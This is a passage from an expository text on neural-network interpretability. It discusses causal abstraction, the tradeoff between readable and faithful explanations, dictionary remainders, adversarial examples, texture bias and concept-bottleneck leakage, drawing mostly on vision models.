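The map in the proof handles every mixed state separately, so it is an extreme case of overfitting. One remedy is to learn the alignment on some inputs and test it on others of a different kind. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a nonlinear map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, includes this kind of test, with a private test set of names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

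*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) extends the idea to new versions of a task. If a network uses an algorithm, that algorithm should also predict its behaviour when the task involves, say, shapes and arrows. This assumes that the network solves both versions in the same way, so a failed prediction may mean either that the original description was wrong or that the network does something different in the new version. A parasite feature might also pass this test, because a unit that records gender would probably do so for new sentences too.

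The coloured-digit experiment showed that unusual inputs and interventions can rule out a plausible description of a vision network. However, it compared the cues a network might use rather than different ways of mapping the same algorithm onto the network.

One could also choose the simplest description that fits, but which one is simplest depends on the vocabulary. If "or", "and" and "without" each count as one step, both descriptions of the profile network take three steps. With only "and", "or" and "not", the description based on "A or B" takes four steps and the one based on "A without B" takes five. We would then choose the four-step description, even though the network implements the other one. Méloux and colleagues likewise report that neither simplicity nor sparsity was enough to narrow the candidates to one explanation in their small networks.

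It makes more sense to also count the complexity of the map. A rotation of two activations needs only one angle, while the maps in the profile example need a separate choice for each of 12 mixed states. The Pythia results suggest that this measure reflects a real property of the network, because simpler maps were enough later in training. But researchers still have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Those who trained classifiers to decode information from activations faced the same question and, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, never settled it.

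### Several descriptions for different purposes

Some researchers don't think an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* similarly accepts that a network implements an algorithm even if the match between them depends on a flexible map, because the match makes it possible in principle to control the network. The paper holds that which explanation is *good* depends on the user's goals and background knowledge.

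Either description will do when the two agree about everything the user needs, as they do for someone who only wants to know when the profile network answers "profile". But someone who wants the network to stop responding to faces that show only the left eye can set the left unit to zero. The description based on "A or B" and "A and B" has no variable for this, because both of its variables have the same values for left and right profiles.

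## What readability costs in faithfulness

A description that suits one purpose still leaves out most of the mechanism. It may be too short to include everything that affects the output. The dictionary of features it draws on may miss part of what a layer contains, or the network may use something that people have no word for. A longer description fixes only the first of these problems. A better dictionary would capture more of the layer, but people may not be able to name the features it adds.

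### Many small contributions

Suppose that 100 features contribute to a bus score and that the kth largest contribution is 1/k. The contributions add up to 5.19, and the top ten add up to 2.93, which is 56% of the total. A description has to include 60 features to cover 90% of the total and 95 to cover 99%.

How much faithfulness a short explanation loses depends on how fast the contributions shrink. If 100 contributions shrank as 1/k², the top ten would carry 95% of the total, and if they were all equal, only 10%. Real networks seem to vary. In the scene classifier from 2020, the 20 of 512 units that mattered most for ski resorts kept 88% of the full layer's advantage over guessing. The class circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found in a vision transformer were also a small part of the network, but many had well over 100 edges, too many for a person to keep in mind.

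A short description is less reliable for borderline buses than for obvious ones, and the share of the total doesn't show this. If the top ten contributions all favour "bus", the other 90 can't reverse the decision, because they add up to only 2.26 even if they all count against it. But if the top ten nearly cancel out and leave a balance of 0.1 in favour of "bus", the other 90 can reverse it. With random signs, they typically add up to about 0.3 in either direction, and they reverse the decision in more than a third of such images.

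Chen and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when choosing settings for their transcoders. They tried four dictionary sizes, from 1,536 to 12,288 features, and five strengths of the sparsity penalty. They scored the results by explained variance, which measures how well the transcoder reproduces the network's activations, and by monosemanticity, a computed score for how interpretable the features are. Larger dictionaries and denser codes, in which more features are active at once, explained more variance but were less monosemantic.

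The effect of density makes sense because if only a few features can be active, each has to represent something important, whereas a dense code has room for features that make small corrections to the others. The effect of dictionary size is more surprising, because a larger dictionary could give every meaning its own feature. Chen and colleagues ran this sweep on only one network, a version of CLIP, and the monosemanticity score may not match what people find understandable.

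In the sweep, faithfulness also traded off against readability within one method. But at the same size and sparsity, transcoders gave more faithful graphs than sparse autoencoders, so some of the loss of faithfulness in the autoencoder graphs came from the method rather than from sparsity.

### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think that the problem of length is fatal to mechanistic explanation. Their AI Frontiers essay makes roughly the following argument:

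1. Large networks are complex systems, with countless weak, nonlinear connections, and their complexity makes them more capable.
2. Scientists don't understand complex systems by tracing the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow individual molecules.
3. People need short explanations, but the weights of today's most advanced models take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what such a model does, the model could probably have been much simpler.
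4. Short explanations leave out edge cases, in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often where the risks are.

The bus example shows how a readable description of a network can miss edge cases. This happened with the rebuilt curve circuit in InceptionV1, whose few rules missed much of the trained units' tolerance for different colours and textures.

The argument about size is weaker. It depends partly on the size of the largest language models. ViT-Base, with 86 million parameters, takes up only about 344 megabytes at four bytes per weight, though that is still 344,000 times as long as a one-kilobyte paragraph. The bigger problem is that the argument leaves out what the reader already knows. "Windows above wheels, with lettering" is short because the reader can already recognise a wheel. To run this sentence in place of the network, someone would first have to build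 a wheel detector. A short explanation can therefore be true even if the network it describes has to be large.

Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. This is a good argument against simple rules about pixels, but it doesn't rule out simple rules about concepts that the network takes millions of weights to compute.

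The comparison with meteorology is also a stronger objection to reading a network unit by unit than to concept graphs, which group many small variables into fewer large ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, and a feature direction is such a pattern. They also point out that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. But in a network with a residual stream, this may only mean that each layer adds a little to the stream, and researchers could still explain what it adds.

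Their last argument is the field's track record, which they consider very poor. They cite a months-long study of the language model Chinchilla that found a group of neurons whose performance declined when the task's format changed slightly. They also cite Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give sparse autoencoders lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

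Some later work on vision networks has had better results, using circuits to protect CLIP from misleading text and to reduce its errors on images of waterbirds against land backgrounds. Neither method requires anyone to understand the circuit, so these results show that finding circuits can be useful, but not that a short explanation of them would be.

One could also write a separate explanation for each image or class instead of a single short one. Each would be easy to read and could cover its own edge cases. But someone who wants to be sure that no class depends on, say, a photographer's watermark would have to read all of them.

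### What a dictionary leaves out

A description can include every feature in a dictionary and still be incomplete, because the dictionary doesn't fully reproduce the layer. If a is an activation vector and â is the dictionary's reconstruction, the *remainder* is a − â. Researchers usually measure it by explained variance,

1 − (sum of ‖a − â‖²) / (sum of ‖a − ā‖²),

where both sums run over many activations and ā is their average.

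A high explained variance can make a reconstruction seem more accurate than it is, because the formula squares the lengths. When a dictionary explains 90% of the variance, the part it misses is typically √0.1 = 32% as long as the activation's distance from the average. For the supervised networks in the 2026 human study, whose dictionaries explained about 71.5%, the missed part is 53% as long.

Explained variance also doesn't measure how much the network uses the information a dictionary leaves out. Suppose a layer stores two independent quantities in separate directions: background brightness, with a variance of 100, and the presence of wheels, with a variance of 1. A dictionary that contains only brightness explains 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance. If the bus score depends only on wheels, this dictionary omits all the information the score uses. A dictionary that contains only wheels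 would explain about 1% of the variance and preserve the bus score perfectly.

Rare concepts are especially likely to end up in the remainder. Suppose two concepts both have strength 1 when present, but one appears in 5% of patches and the other in 0.01%. Leaving out the common concept adds 0.05 to the average squared error, while leaving out the rare one adds only 0.0001. If the dictionary has room for only one, training will favour the common concept, even though the rare one might determine how the network classifies an unusual image. A dictionary can therefore lose the same edge cases that a short description loses.

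An experimenter can test whether a network depends on the part of a layer's activations that the dictionary misses by replacing the activations with their reconstructions and running the rest of the network. The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, since any error of that length might lower accuracy somewhat. A useful control is to add random errors of the same length to the original activations. If the reconstructions lower accuracy more than the random errors do, later layers probably use something that the dictionary missed.

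A common faithfulness score can hide this problem. The version that Chen and colleagues use compares a circuit with the full graph of features. If the full graph uses the transcoder's approximations, a score of 1 means only that the circuit preserves what the transcoder captured. The circuit should be compared with the original network instead.

One remedy is to train the autoencoders mainly to preserve the network's output probabilities, as Harradon and colleagues did, which should keep whatever matters most to the output out of the remainder. Another is to add the remainder to the graph as a node labelled "unexplained", so that the numbers add up exactly and readers can see how much of a prediction passes through that node.

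### Patterns that people cannot see

Even a perfect dictionary might contain features that people can't name. The best-known evidence comes from research on *adversarial examples*, images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes work because they alter patterns that do help predict the class.

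"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, normalized to mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means the feature correlates with the label. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero even after an adversary changes every image, within a fixed limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*.

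A feature can be non-robust because it adds up tiny amounts of evidence from the whole image. A 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose, unrealistically, that these vary independently with a variance of 1, and that a feature sums them with weights of +1/388 or −1/388, so its variance is also about 1. If an adversary changes every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the feature, the feature falls by 150,528 × 0.01/388 = 3.9 standard deviations.

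Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns are enough to learn from.

1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classifies the photograph as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the changed photograph "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on unchanged photographs with the correct labels.

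In a second version, the new label depended on the original class, so that all dogs might become "cats".

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| changed, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| changed, with labels that depend on the class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most impressive, because everything a person can see in those training images is paired with the wrong label. A network that had learned to label anything that looks like a dog "cat" would misclassify real dogs. The new networks must have learned from the small changes, and what they learned also applied to ordinary photographs.

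Ilyas and colleagues argue that if networks rely on non-robust features, and people can't understand those features, no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. They conclude that researchers have to change how they train networks to get explanations that are both.

The experiment supports the claim that networks can use non-robust features, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on them. In the version with random labels, only these features predicted the label well. In the other version, a dog's ears and fur also predicted the new label, and the network still learned from the small changes. But in an ordinary photograph, both kinds of feature indicate the same class, and a network might rely mostly on ears and fur. An explanation that mentioned only ears and fur would then be incomplete, but not useless.

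The claim that people can't understand non-robust features is more doubtful, because these features are defined by how easily an adversary can change them, not by whether people can understand them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with robust features, so they may be more interpretable than adversarial changes make them look. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images and scored well above chance on most of them. This suggests that people can see some of what the network responds to, although they may just have been good at guessing from a short list of labels.

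An adversarial example also doesn't have to involve a useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention earlier work that constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify photographs. So fooling a network doesn't prove that the network has a concept people lack.

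### Elephant skin on a cat

People can have a word for what a network uses and still explain the network wrongly, because they assume it uses the same cues as they do. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which cues networks use with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%. People mostly go by shape in such images. "Elephant skin" could be both a readable and a faithful description of what the network used. But a person who labelled a unit "elephant" after looking at photographs of elephants would probably have the shape in mind.

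In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute how general the result is. They argue that forcing a network to choose between conflicting cues confounds the measurement. For example, a network that adds 0.6 for a matching texture and 0.5 for a matching shape will follow texture in every conflict, although shape provides nearly half of its evidence. They instead suppressed one kind of cue at a time and measured how performance changed. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods substantially reduce this reliance. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

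The cues a network uses depend on its training, so its design alone doesn't determine the words needed to describe it. When Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same type of network on images with altered textures, it learned to use shape.

### Interference between ordinary features

Superposition offers a different explanation of adversarial examples, one that doesn't require the network to have a separate concept for the invisible changes. Elhage and colleagues suggested the connection in 2022 but hesitated to say how much it matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause.

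Suppose a wheel feature overlaps slightly with 100 other features (a dot product of 0.05 with each) and has a bias of −0.3 to suppress interference. In an ordinary photograph, three of the others are active at strength 1 and add 0.15 to the wheel reading, which the bias removes. An adversary changes the image so that all 100 are active at strength 0.1. Together, these small activations add 0.5, so the wheel feature fires at 0.2 even though the image contains no wheel. The change looks like noise because the 100 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "wheel".

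Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that store up to 100 features in 20 units. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. Including adversarial examples in training made the networks harder to attack and reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a substitute for measuring superposition in ResNet18, because researchers can't measure it directly in a real network. Networks trained to resist stronger attacks had a lower error at the same sparsity. Gorton and Lewis can't think of any explanation other than reduced superposition. But robust training might also make activations vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before.

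They also counted the active autoencoder features. In the last layer they tested, a strong attack raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks activate many features at once. A weaker attack raised it only to 128. The autoencoders were presumably trained on ordinary images, so the strong attack may also have produced activations that the autoencoders represent badly.

The theory also has to explain why a new network can learn from mislabelled adversarial images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful for ordinary images. This would presumably help a new network only if its features overlapped in a similar way, which the experiments on small networks don't test.

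If superposition is the main cause, people may need fewer new words than the 2019 theory implies, because every feature involved could be as ordinary as "fur" or "lettering". But an explanation of why an image fooled the network would have to list 100 weak overlaps, and its length would make it hard to read.

### Training towards human similarity judgements

If networks group the world differently from people, researchers can try to change the networks. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, using a task in which people pick the odd one out of three images. *Nature* later published the paper (Google DeepMind, 2025).

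1. Adjust the representations of a large vision network, the teacher, to match people's choices and their uncertainty on an existing set of object photographs.
2. Use the teacher to group ImageNet's photographs into broad clusters. Make sets of three, with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. Record how similar the teacher considers each pair in a set.
4. Train other networks to reproduce these similarities, while keeping their weights close to the original values.

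The researchers then collected new judgements from 473 people. On sets of three images from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time. The average person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time.

The training also corrected some odd groupings. One vision transformer had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after the training it placed them near other animals.

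Bringing the networks' categories closer to people's did not generally make the networks worse at other tasks. Their accuracy when learning a class from one labelled example improved in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that tend to fool classifiers, rose for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

However, Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't test whether people find the trained networks easier to understand. A network can agree with people about which images are similar without having readable features. Rotating a layer's axes doesn't change the dot product between any two images, so the network agrees with people as much as before. Yet randomly rotating AlexNet's axes left far fewer concepts with a matching unit. The human study of 2026 found some correlation between human-like groupings and understandable features, but only across six networks. A direct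 test would show people features from the same network before and after this training.

### Teaching people new concepts

The alternative is to expand the vocabulary, since a feature may lack a name only because nobody has needed one yet. People often learn to recognize things they had no word for, as wine tasters and radiologists do. Researchers on vision networks have already added terms of their own, such as "high–low frequency detector". No everyday word describes what this detector responds to, but most people could probably find examples once it was explained to them.

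This works only if people can perceive the pattern. A non-robust feature that depends on changes of 1% in every pixel may be easy to define with a formula but impossible to recognise in a photograph. A computer could amplify the pattern or display its strength as a number, but people would then be relying on an instrument instead of seeing the pattern in the photograph itself. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* asks whether we would use such features in our own categories if we could recognise them. If we would, only our eyesight prevents us from using them as concepts.

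New words also take time to learn. The transcoders for a 12-layer transformer contain 73,728 features. Even if only one in ten needed a new word, a person would have to learn more than 7,000 words. At this scale, teaching people the vocabulary has the same problem as giving them a description that is too long.

Experimenters could test whether people can learn to recognize an unnamed feature by training them on examples, with feedback, and then asking them where it fires in new photographs. Most experiments so far have tested what people understand from a brief look at an explanation, which probably underestimates what they could learn.

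### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A *concept bottleneck model* seems to avoid all these losses, because the network first scores named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. If it has twenty concepts, a person can read all twenty scores. People can also correct a wrong score and let the model predict again, as Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) note in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*.

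But a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a model has to tell buses from lorries using a single concept, "wheels". Both have wheels, so the concept shouldn't help. During training, however, the model learns to give buses a wheel score of 0.90 and lorries a score of 0.96. The last layer computes

bus score = 0.93 − wheel score

and answers "bus" if the result is above zero. The model is now right about every image. It is also right about the concept every time, since both scores clearly mean that wheels are present. Researchers call this *leakage*, because information about the class has leaked through a score that was supposed to represent only wheels.

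The explanation "it has wheels, so it is a bus" is readable but false. The class does depend on the wheel score, but the last layer uses the small difference between 0.90 and 0.96, which has nothing to do with whether wheels are present. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a person looking at a bus sets the wheel score to 1 to confirm that it has wheels, the bus score becomes −0.07 and the model predicts "lorry".

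Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 closes this channel. Buses and lorries then both get a 1, and the model can only guess between them. To recover the lost accuracy without reopening the channel, someone has to add a concept that separates the two, such as "rows of windows". Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, so they could distinguish 1,000 classes, but only if every class had its own combination, which is rarely true of the concepts people use.

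Even rounded concept scores can leak information about the class. If the model marks "lettering" as absent whenever it sees a lorry, including lorries with lettering, its mistakes reveal the class. An experimenter can check whether the scores predict the class better than the correct concept labels do. If so, the scores must contain information that isn't in the labels.

### Rules that do not explain the classifier

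FLUENT, a system by Mirhaji and colleagues, explains an image with rules written by experts. For example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs.

1. Researchers train one predictor for the class and one for each concept, all on top of the same pretrained network.
2. They measure how often each predictor is wrong.
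3. For a new image, FLUENT scores every rule by how well it fits the predicted class and concepts, given those error rates, and selects the rule with the highest score.
4. It highlights the concepts that the rule requires. For concepts that should be absent, it shows a similar picture that contains them, so that the user can learn what they look like.

Anyone who has learned the concepts can read the rules, which can combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not" in ways that most concept graphs can't express. But Mirhaji and colleagues say that a selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal reasoning. The classifier makes its prediction without using the rules or the concept predictors.

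Their results show that the rules and the classifier can disagree on many images. On a set of artificial images with three classes, one classifier based on a ResNet-50 was right 39.0% of the time, while the class implied by the selected rule was right 85.3% of the time. The two therefore disagreed on at least 46.3% of the images, and in those cases the rule can't explain the classifier's answer. On photographs of bees, the rules were less accurate than the classifier for all 12 networks tested. For one ConvNeXt network, the classifier was right 99.7% of the time and the rules 85.8%, so they disagreed on at least 13.9% of the images.

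Even a correct rule on the bee photographs is weak evidence that the system detected the right concepts. Mirhaji and colleagues assigned the same concepts to every photograph in a class without checking whether they were visible, so a bee with its legs hidden was still labeled as having pollen on them. They haven't yet tested whether the explanations help users.

FLUENT may still be useful to someone who wants to learn how to identify bees or get a second opinion on the classifier. In a concept bottleneck model, the class depends on the concept scores, but the scores may not mean what their names suggest. Experts defined FLUENT's concepts and rules, but the classifier doesn't use them. Both can produce the sentence "this is a green metallic sweat bee because its head is green", and a user can't tell from it whether the network's answer depended on the colour of the head.

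### Whether the tradeoff is necessary

For a given network and a fixed vocabulary, some tradeoff between readability and faithfulness is unavoidable. Allowing a longer description can't make the best available one less faithful, since the shorter one is still allowed. But this doesn't determine how much faithfulness each extra line adds, and the difference between transcoders and sparse autoencoders shows that at least some methods lose more faithfulness than they have to.

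Researchers can also change the network, which in theory may or may not reduce its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simple task in which a classifier has to lose some accuracy to stop using non-robust features. They also describe a very similar task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and easy to attack. In that case, the training method causes the vulnerability, and a better method could remove it without reducing accuracy.

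Gorton and Lewis are more pessimistic, arguing that superposition lets a network act like a much larger one in which few units are active, so removing it reduces the network's capacity. If they are right, a wider network might be able to store the same features with less overlap. It would then be more readable without being less accurate, but it would need more computation. To test this, researchers could train networks of increasing width to the same accuracy and check whether features overlap less in the wider ones, but they would first need a way to measure superposition in real networks.
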